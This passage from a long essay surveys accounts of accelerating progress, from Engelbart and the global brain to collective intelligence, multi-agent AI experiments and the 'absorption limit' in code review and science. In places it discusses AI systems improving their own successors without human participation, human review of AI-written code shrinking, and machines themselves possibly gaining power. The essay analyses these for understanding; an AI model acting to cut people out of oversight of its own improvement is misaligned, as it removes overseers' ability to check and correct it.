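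Some people who use AI for a task may never learn to do it themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50% on a test afterward, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code. They all had the same tool, so how they used it probably mattered, as Engelbart would have expected. However, the programmers chose their own methods, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

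Licklider had people set goals as well as check answers. Goals can't be measured for accuracy, and a person can keep setting them after the machine has become better at everything else. But setting goals doesn't improve the machine's reasoning. If that machine improves its own tools, people no longer take part in the improvement, and the process is the one Good described, even if a person still owns the machine and tells it what to work on.

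## Networks and societies as the thinking system

Engelbart treated a person's tools, language and training as parts of one thinking system. Other writers extend the system to whole networks of people, institutions and machines. Nobody knows how to build an airliner from ore and crude oil, but thousands of companies working together build more than a thousand a year, so a network can hold knowledge that none of its members has. The global brain is the bolder idea that people, computers and their links form one system that thinks at a planetary scale and gets more intelligent as the links improve. On this view, no individual mind has to become superhuman. Vinge, who listed the internet among his routes to the singularity, still wanted the network as a whole to count as a superhuman being.

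### From the noosphere to the metasystem

The idea of a global brain descends from the noosphere, a word built on the Greek for "mind". The Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945) that the philosopher Édouard Le Roy introduced the concept in lectures in Paris in 1927, after developing it with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. For Vernadsky, the noosphere was a stage in the earth's history in which human thought and work had become a geological force. Industry was producing billions of tons of metallic iron, which is rare in nature, and radio let people speak instantly across the planet. He admitted that he couldn't explain how thought, which is not a form of energy, changes matter. His noosphere doesn't need a collective mind, since people can change the chemistry of the oceans without agreeing with one another.

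In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin claimed that humanity was becoming a "Brain of brains". He described a feedback loop in which machines take over routine labor, which frees people to do research, which produces better machines. He also pointed to ideas such as the atom and evolution, which no one person could have worked out or mastered alone but which everyone can now use. He conceded that no distinct center of superhuman consciousness had appeared, and thought that humanity might take several million years to complete itself around one. The feedback loop doesn't depend on such a center, so it could be real even if a collective consciousness never forms.

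Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, replaced Teilhard's mysticism with a definition. *The Metasystem Transition*, which he co-wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web, describes a transition in which several copies or variants of a system join a larger system with a new mechanism for controlling them. Single cells became many-celled organisms this way. Computing went through a similar change when it moved from mechanical calculators, which only do arithmetic, to computers, which have a program that controls the arithmetic. Compilers later added another level by writing the detailed program from a simpler one.

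Turchin (1977), in *The Phenomenon of Science*, thought the same process might eventually unite people in a "Super-Being", but warned that a crude version of this idea could lead to a totalitarian state. He had some experience of this danger, as he lost his job in 1974 after defending the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

Turchin's definition identifies control, which isn't the same as thought. Principia Cybernetica Web lists an army formed from conscripts as a typical example. A worldwide dictatorship would fit the definition better than Wikipedia does, because Wikipedia's volunteers mostly decide for themselves what to write.

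### Heylighen's loop

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, noticed that earlier accounts left out how a higher level of organization would emerge. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* criticizes the argument that it should emerge because the number of people is approaching the number of neurons in a brain, given as 10 billion. He calls this a coarse analogy. Later research put the neuron count much higher, at about 86 billion, and a large number of cells does not by itself produce thought, since a liver has even more.

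In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen starts his explanation with competition. A company, tool or method that achieves more with less tends to displace its rivals. As a result, goods and information move more easily, and people affect one another over greater distances. They get in one another's way more often but can also help one another without intending to.

Heylighen's main example of unintended help is a path through tall grass. One animal flattens the grass, which makes the route easier for the next, and eventually a clear trail forms that nobody planned. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through changes that individuals leave in a shared environment. An ant that finds food marks its route with scent, and other ants follow the route and add to the scent. The colony's trails together form a map that no single ant has memorized.

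The web allows two kinds of stigmergy. In one, people's choices rank what already exists, as when Google treats links to a page as evidence of its importance. In the other, people build on what somebody else left, as when strangers edit the same Wikipedia article. Heylighen compares the first to the strengthening of well-used connections in the brain and the second to conscious thought, in which people write down half an idea, look at it and improve it. He argues that over time the medium changes from a passive store into something that directs people's activity. Better media also help good ideas spread, including ideas that improve the media.

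The loop can be written as an equation. If K is knowledge, M is how well the medium spreads and combines it, and c sets the pace, then

dK/dt = cMK

If M stays fixed, knowledge grows exponentially. If M rises with knowledge as K^s, the feedback exponent is p = 1 + s, so any continuing improvement in the medium produces a finite-time singularity. Heylighen extrapolated the singularity to about 2040 and interpreted it as a transition to the global brain rather than literally infinite knowledge.

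But M has to measure how much people gain from the medium, which rises much more slowly than the medium's speed. Heylighen estimated that a letter carried on horseback moved information at about 0.03 bits per second, while the best fiber-optic links were about 100 billion times faster. Knowledge doesn't grow 100 billion times faster than it did in 1800. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of plain text per second, so even the 300-bit-per-second connections of the 1960s could deliver text faster than most people could read it. When M stops rising, p falls back to 1.

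Heylighen also hoped that growth in "human potential", including health and education, would replace the population growth that had driven Kremer's loop. Adults worldwide averaged about three years of schooling in 1950 and about eight in 2010. That is a big improvement, but years of schooling cannot keep increasing indefinitely because human lifespans are limited.

Groups can also learn the wrong thing through shared media. An ant marks a trail after finding food, but a link or a click raises a page's ranking whether or not the page is true. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided some participants into eight separate groups, each of which could see its own download counts. The counts made popular songs more popular, but different songs became hits in different groups.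 The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so the groups had learned something, but much of the ranking was luck.

Wikipedia is better evidence for Heylighen, because its editors check one another's work and have produced something none of them could have written alone. But the number of active editors on the English version peaked in 2007, the year he wrote, and fell by more than a third over the next six years. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues attributed much of the decline to rules and automated tools that editors had adopted to keep out vandalism, but which also drove away well-meaning newcomers. The medium had started to direct people, as Heylighen predicted, but it stopped reducing the friction between them.

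### Can an isolated machine explode?

Heylighen used the global brain to argue against the machine-centered singularity. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argued that intelligence develops through constant, rich interaction between a body and its surroundings. A program that redesigned itself in isolation could not test its new ideas in the world. Heylighen concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only across a network of people, computers and other technology.

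The argument is strongest where knowledge depends on experiments. A machine without access to experiments couldn't discover which drug cures a disease, however quickly it thought. The argument is much weaker in games, programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and Go and, by playing against itself, learned to play both far better than any person.

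AI developers don't isolate their systems from the world, which is a bigger problem for Heylighen's argument. Current systems read the web, run programs, see the results and talk to more people than any human could. Chalmers discussed a sealed AI mainly as a possible safety measure, and Heylighen's argument gives good reason to expect that such a system would be less useful. But once a machine has access to the world, the argument no longer rules out an intelligence explosion. Experiments would still limit its speed, but the argument doesn't show that the intelligence has to belong to the whole network. One company's AI system could use the network for information and experiments while doing nearly all the thinking itself.

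### Language models as shared media

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) offers a way to fit language models into this tradition. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote it with the sociologist James Evans and Cosma Shalizi, who had placed the singularity in the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people should compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies instead of treating them as intelligent agents.

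Farrell and colleagues compare language models to market prices. When frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises and people elsewhere drink less of it without knowing about the frost. The price compresses a lot of information into one number, which loses most of the detail but lets millions of people adjust. In their view, a language model similarly condenses text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated the model's answers during training. A model can also reorganize what it has summarized, for example by turning an ornate argument into plain language.

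These summaries can do great damage through what they omit. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which watched a few key variables while dangerous problems built up in the housing market. They worry that large models will likewise be more accurate about common situations than rare ones, and so make culture more uniform.

Some evidence supports this worry. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, but those stories were more similar to one another. If a network's intelligence depends on its members trying different things, help that improves each member's work can make the network less intelligent.

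The claim that large models are not agents is much less convincing now than when Farrell and colleagues made it. They wrote that agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their models of it and invent new goals, and that making large models bigger wouldn't turn them into agents. AI systems now test their own programs, change plans when something fails, and have found mathematical results that no one had written down. It is less clear whether they invent their own goals.

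But a technology can both carry culture and act as an agent, as a schoolteacher does. Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which describes AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution. Their view remains a reasonable account of where models get most of their knowledge and how they could transform society without superintelligence, but it is a poor guide to what models can't do.

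### A social intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect this explosion to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together, with intelligence growing "like a city". They reject the picture of one enormous mind that improves itself.

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better brains. Language let each generation start from what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate work over periods longer than any member's career. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how they affected the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

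They also claim that, earlier, primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. This is disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The later examples are more convincing, but they show that social organization mattered when nobody could build a better brain. They don't show whether it will matter more than individual intelligence now that engineers can improve individual machines too.

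Evans and colleagues also found something like a society inside single AI models. Some models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim, Evans and others report that this writing often reads like a debate, with questions, objections and reconciliation. Developers hadn't asked for this, but it became more common when training rewarded only correct answers. To test whether it helped, the researchers strengthened an internal feature of one small model that was associated with surprise in conversation. The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27% to 55%.

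This is good evidence that self-questioning helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that intelligence has to be social, because all the "participants" in the debate use the same network and have the same information. The process resembles a person arguing with herself before making a decision, which may improve the decision without involving anyone else.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

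Research on small groups tests more directly whether the whole is what thinks. If it is, how people interact should matter more than how clever each of them is. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) made nearly this claim about society in *A World of Views*. They thought society depended much less on its members' characteristics than on their interactions. They expected a gradual "intelligence expansion" in which people understand their surroundings better, change them, and then have to understand the changes, but they warned that understanding was falling behind the changes.

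Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do on the different parts of an IQ test. The researchers called this common factor a "c factor". It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. According to *Measuring Collective Intelligence*, from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, groups scored higher when their members were more socially sensitive and participated more equally.

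Bates and Gupta (2016) got almost the opposite result in *Smart groups of smart people*. By their account, members' IQ explained only 3% of the differences between groups in the original study. In their own three studies, with 312 people, it explained about 80%, and equal turn-taking didn't help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson then reexamined the data behind the c factor and argued that there wasn't enough evidence for a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) responded to this criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

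In 2021 Christoph Riedl, working with Woolley, Malone and others, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. They had much more data than Bates and Gupta, though it came partly from the team that proposed the factor. The safest reading is that some groups are better than others across many tasks, and that both the members and their cooperation contribute. How much each contributes seems to depend on the tasks and the people.

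Even if the c factor were well established, it would be little evidence for a global brain. It measures differences between groups, and it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member. The groups had at most five people, and nobody tested whether larger ones became more intelligent or got better at improving themselves. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, by Barlow and Dennis, suggests that the result may not carry over to the internet either.

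### Many agents against one

AI agents make the comparison easier, because a researcher can give one agent and a team the same model, tools and computing budget. Without an equal budget, it is hard to say what a team adds. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a related test, the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance.

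Yubin Kim and colleagues controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On web research, the best team scored about 9% higher. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

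Debate between agents seems to add less than Evans and colleagues would expect. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li found that most of the benefit came from asking several agents and taking the majority answer. Voting works well when the agents' mistakes are independent. With 101 agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is then right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and if all their mistakes are shared, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

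*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) went further by having one agent play all the roles in turn. Across seven benchmarks, the single agent matched teams whose members all used the same model. In such cases the team is mainly a way of organizing one model's work. Dividing up a job still saves time, and the large teams of agents that proved theorems in 2026 suggest how valuable that can be. Agents with different models, tools or information could also contribute knowledge that a single agent lacks, which is closer to what Heylighen and Evans have in mind.

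### Thinking or just well coordinated?

Traffic lights coordinate thousands of drivers, but few people would say that an intersection thinks. A reasonable test for thinking is whether the network itself fits Farrell and colleagues' description of an agent. It would have to build models of its surroundings, revise them when they fail, and choose new goals, in ways that can't be traced to one member or to a simple vote.

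The coffee market fails this test. Prices respond to a frost, but a person or a company has to suspect that frosts are becoming more common and start looking for a hardier plant. Science does much better. Researchers who have never met correct one another's errors, and the resulting theories are often too large for any one person to master. Science has also changed its own methods, for example by adopting randomized trials. Individual scientists still propose nearly every question and every change, so whether science counts as a thinking system depends partly on how the term is defined. But science does correct itself, and that ability is what could feed further growth.

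Connecting many agents doesn't automatically create this capacity. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of what is coming. Thousands of agents posted there in its first few days, but they had very little conversation to learn from. David Holtz of Columbia Business School analyzed that period and found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of the messages were exact copies of a few templates.

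The agents will presumably get better at this, and the social account will then begin to resemble Good's. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to share the network with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With 800 billion agents, people would make up about 1% of the network. Companies can copy agents in minutes and improve them all at once, so most of the growth in the network's intelligence would come from machines. If those agents also design their successors, the result is an intelligence explosion produced by a population. Good's loop doesn't require a single designer, and the estimates of software returns already treat AI researchers as a workforce of millions of copies.

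The two accounts would still differ over what limits the process. If people remain a bottleneck, the network can improve only as fast as its institutions let people and machines work together. Evans and colleagues therefore want as much effort to go into building institutions for agents, with defined roles and checks on power, as into building the agents. If machines can do all the work, better institutions may make the explosion safer, but it will no longer depend on people.

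## When knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it

A discovery has no effect until someone finds it, decides whether to trust it, and uses it. The absorption limit is the point where new knowledge appears faster than people and institutions can do these things. This limit eventually becomes a problem for every knowledge-based account of a singularity, because faster research, easier access, better tools and wider networks all give people more to read and check.

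Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 promising experiments a month and can run all 10. A new tool doubles the number of ideas to 20. The lab can still run only 10 experiments, so its list of untested ideas grows by 10 every month. It benefits if it can tell which ideas are best, but it does not produce results any faster.

### Judge's cognitive singularity

Anthony Judge spent much of his career cataloging world problems at the Union of International Associations in Brussels. In *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009), an essay on his website Laetus in Praesens, he called this limit a "cognitive singularity". It occurs when people generate more knowledge of immediate relevance to their society's viability than any person or group can process.

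Judge's essay begins by listing reasons people fail to agree on how to deal with global crises. Attention is scarce even with personalized search engines. People spend it on short-term priorities, and they keep having to learn new applications that are supposed to relieve the overload. Computers process more and more information, while people become less able to confirm that the results are valid. Judge thought coherent action was improbable under these conditions, and he suggested using the black swan as an emblem of probable collapse to remind people to prepare.

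Most of this describes a breakdown, but Judge also thought the condition might point to a metasystem transition, Turchin's term for the emergence of a new level of control. He didn't say what would exercise that control or how to measure how close a society is to the limit. Economists have described the problem more precisely.

### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. People can test only a limited number of pairs a year, just as they can absorb only a limited number of recorded findings. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited much more by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones than by their ability to think of them.

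Suppose researchers can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year, and 1 in 100 yields a useful new idea. They gain 10 ideas a year, however many pairs are waiting. If they start with 100 ideas, each new one can pair with about 100 others, so the first year's 10 discoveries create about 1,000 new pairs, as many as the researchers tested that year. After that, the backlog grows every year. By the time they have 200 ideas, a year's discoveries create about 2,000 new pairs.

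Hiring more researchers speeds up discovery, but it also makes the backlog grow faster, because each test now creates more than one new pair of ideas on average. With a success rate of 1 in 100, this happens once there are more than 100 ideas.

In Weitzman's model, society pays for testing out of its income, so the capacity to test grows with the economy. The economy eventually settles into ordinary exponential growth (p = 1). The growth rate still depends on how much people invest in research, but no longer on the number of untried combinations.

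Charles Jones, whose growth equation relates progress to the number of researchers, later combined Weitzman's idea with a model of how the quality of ideas varies. If each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, 20 ingredients allow about a million recipes and 40 allow about a trillion. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding recipes are very rare. The best of a million recipes is then about 14 times as good as the average and the best of a trillion is about 28 times as good, so testing a million times as many recipes only doubles the quality of the best one.

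So even unlimited testing might not produce runaway growth. This depends on how rare outstanding ideas are, which nobody knows for most fields. If they are more common than the exponential distribution implies, faster testing would help much more.

### Training longer and knowing less of the whole

Researchers also have to learn what others have done before they can add to it. People can copy recorded knowledge quickly, but everyone is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited speed. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that one first has to climb up the giants' backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

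Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. The invention of the microprocessor is an example of the second choice. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

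To test the theory, Benjamin Jones used American patents from 1975 to 1999 and wrote a program that found the ages of about 55,000 inventors on a birthday website. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and the increase appeared in all 36 technical categories. People who invented alone became less likely to switch fields between patents.

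Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialized, in fields where patents built on more earlier patents. But inventors in those fields were no older when they got their first patent. Jones argues that this is because people choose between fields, and few will train longer for one that pays no better than another. In a field with more to learn, they learn a smaller part of it instead.

The website had birthdays for only about a quarter of the inventors Jones looked up, and they were not a random sample. Cheaper travel and communication could also explain larger teams, though not why inventors started later. The rise in starting age is too small to explain much of the fall in research productivity by itself. At 0.66 years per decade, inventors lose about three years over half a century, less than a tenth of a 35-year career. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of the reason ideas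 are getting harder to find, most of its effect must come from specialization, which is more difficult to measure.

Whole fields can have a similar problem. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. When electrical engineers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received about 9% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received about 17%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper had less chance of joining it.

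Chu and Evans argue that overwhelmed readers fall back on papers everyone already knows, so new ideas don't get enough attention to catch on. Citations measure attention better than progress, and researchers in a large field may simply have found its best ideas long ago. But if Chu and Evans are right, doubling the number of researchers in a crowded field less than doubles its progress, which means λ is below 1 in Charles Jones's equation.

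### When output doubles and readers don't

AI has made it much cheaper to produce code, papers and hypotheses, and so offers a test of what happens when production outpaces checking. Software has the best records because each stage of the work leaves a trace. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, they estimated these increases:

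| Output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first row probably exaggerates the gain in useful work, since a program can contain more lines without doing more. But the decline continues down the table. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25. If AI output and human effort start with equal weight at some stage, doubling the AI output raises what the stage produces by 21%, and even infinite AI output would raise it by only 26%.

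Once software is written, people still have to use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A larger share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were not very good or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

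In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's more cautious estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, and the rest may come from other changes at the firm.

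The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also looked less closely, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month. Careful human review therefore grew by roughly two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers.

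This resembles Judge's picture of automated processing outrunning human confirmation, but the expected damage didn't appear. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the missing human comments would have caught few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It may take years to learn whether the company raised its absorption limit or just stopped checking changes properly.

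*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that using AI for code reviews eliminated the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. Interviews suggested that teams turned to AI because they already had too much to review.

Office workers describe a similar tradeoff. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports that 6,000 workers in three countries estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but required more than six hours of checking, fixing and rerunning. About 41% sometimes handed in AI work they couldn't have explained. A company that sells workplace AI sponsors the institute behind the survey.

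### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

Scientists have begun to report backlogs like the one in Weitzman's model. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

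Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that leaves less than five and a quarter. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. They may judge more accurately whether their list of untested ideas is growing.

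A growing backlog of ideas can be useful because it gives a lab more to choose from. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and scientists can rank them perfectly. The best 10 out of 20 ideas are on average 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best 10 out of 200 are 2.1 standard deviations better, and the best 10 out of 2,000 are 2.9. Each tenfold increase in ideas helps less than the one before, and real scientists can't rank ideas perfectly. Mihai Codreanu told Annelies Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he thought many were worth considering.

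Scientists may also be choosing safer projects. Gamble reports that about half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most also reported broader research agendas. Hao, Xu and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They used a language model to identify which of about 41 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI work engaged with one another about 22% less.

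Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so these comparisons don't show that AI tripled anyone's output. The 5% narrowing is also modest, and most of the period came before language models. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward topics with plenty of data. If so, the extra papers will accumulate in fields that already have many, where Chu and Evans found that new ideas are least likely to get noticed.

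Journals and conferences depend on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues used about two million preprints to examine how language models affect this system. After scientists began writing with AI, they posted about a third more papers in physics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. More sophisticated writing tended to go with better research in papers written without AI, but with worse research in papers written with it.

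Reviewers have therefore lost an easy clue to a paper's quality just as they have more to read. Suppose they accept 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones. If they receive 100 of each, 80 of the 100 papers they accept are good. If AI adds another 200 weak papers, they have twice as much to read. Even if they read as carefully as before, they accept 80 good papers and 60 weak ones, so only 57% of the papers they accept are good.

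Some machine-written papers already pass peer review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes an AI system called Carl that submitted four papers to an AI conference, with varying amounts of human help. Reviewers who didn't know about Carl accepted three. Four papers are too few to show how good such work usually is, and some of them may have deserved acceptance. But the result means reviewers can't count on spotting machine-written papers and setting them aside.

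### Machines that read and check

One response is to have machines absorb the knowledge too, and they already do much of the reading. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that Jerome Lecoq, a researcher at the Allen Institute in Seattle, used Anthropic's research assistant to write literature reviews. The reviews took far less time than human ones and covered many more papers, but they contained occasional mistakes, so the researchers had to check them carefully.

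How far machines can take over the checking depends on what counts as a check.

| Field | What a machine can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Whether the theorem says what people meant, and whether it matters |
| Software | Whether a program passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Forecasting | How well a model predicts data it has not seen | Whether the future will resemble those data |
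| Medicine | Whether a drug looks promising in data and simulations | Whether it is safe and helps patients |

Computer-checked proof is the strongest case of knowledge that people can use without absorbing all of it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Anyone who trusts the program can use the theorem after reading only its statement and the definitions, even if the proof is thousands of pages long. They need to study the proof only if they want to understand why the theorem is true.

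Fields that can score ideas against data come next. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Google system that writes thousands of versions of a program and scores them against data, so no person has to judge them all. It produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations better than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

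Another Google system, Co-Scientist, uses AI agents to propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Researchers at Stanford used it to identify an approved cancer drug, vorinostat, as a possible treatment for liver scarring. In tests on miniature livers grown from cells, the drug reduced one kind of scarring-related change by 91%. The system helped the researchers read the literature and choose what to test, but scientists still had to run the laboratory test, which can't show whether patients will benefit.

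Robots can automate some laboratory work, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Clinical trials are harder still to speed up. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years requires following patients for five years, however much computing power is available.

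Better selection would help here too. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, and perfect selection would yield ten times as many. A tenfold gain would transform medicine, but better selection could not raise it further, and each drug would still need years of testing. Going further would require simulations of the human body that doctors trusted enough to replace trials.

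### What it would take to remove the limit

Some checking needs very little intelligence. The core of a proof checker is a short program that applies fixed rules, so it can raise the absorption limit in mathematics without understanding the subject. Choosing what deserves attention takes more intelligence. To pick out the few important theorems among a million correct ones, or the one drug worth a ten-year trial, a machine has to predict what each might lead to, which is a large part of what researchers do.

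Shared mistakes limit machine judges, just as they limit voting among copies of one model. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 10% of its papers. A judge that misses a fifth of the errors lets them through in 2% of papers. If the judge is a copy of the same model and misses four-fifths, errors remain in 8%. Experiments and proof checkers don't have this problem, because their results don't depend on what the model has learned.

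People can also absorb more knowledge by organizing themselves better. Specialization, review articles and peer review helped earlier generations cope with more knowledge than one person could master. Engelbart's C work, which improves an organization's ways of improving, was meant to keep producing such gains. But institutions would need to improve very quickly to avoid the glut of unabsorbed knowledge that Vinge expected. The firm that He and colleagues studied tripled its pull requests in about a year, while it takes decades to train an experienced scientist.

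Useful knowledge can grow only as fast as it is produced or absorbed, whichever is slower. If only people absorb it, the pace of absorption depends on how many people there are and how quickly they learn, and the feedback from knowledge is weak. If machines absorb it, and new knowledge makes them better and more numerous, the feedback exponent p in the growth equation can rise above 1.

Removing the limit may therefore require the machine intelligence that the knowledge-based accounts were supposed to do without. That intelligence need not be superhuman, since millions of copies of a system as good as an ordinary reviewer could check more than all human reviewers together. But a system that can read a field, choose the best questions and recognize a good answer can probably also do much of the research, including research on AI. People could stay involved by deciding which results to use,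 but that would keep part of the limit in place.

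## How the accounts differ, tested on recent mathematics

Each account of rapid change relies on something different growing, so each stalls in a different place.

| Account | What grows | Where the loop closes | What is scarce | Does it need a superhuman mind? | Can people foresee the result? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine self-improvement | Machines' ability to do AI research | Better software does the next round of research | Computing power for experiments | Yes for Good and Vinge, but the loop can start without one | Hardly, once machines far outdo people | Owners of the best models and chips, or the machines themselves |
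| Accumulated knowledge | The stock of ideas | Ideas support more researchers, human or machine | Researchers and easy discoveries | No | The growth rate, roughly, but not the discoveries | Whoever can pay for the most research |
| Cheaper access | The share of existing knowledge that people can use | Readers combine what they find and record the result | Readers' time, and tests of their ideas | No | Mostly, because the gains level off | People who had poor access before |
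| Complete information in one field | The share of questions with an immediate answer | Inside the field only | Fresh data, and authority to act on it | No | Yes, because the definition names the end state | The public, or whoever controls the data |
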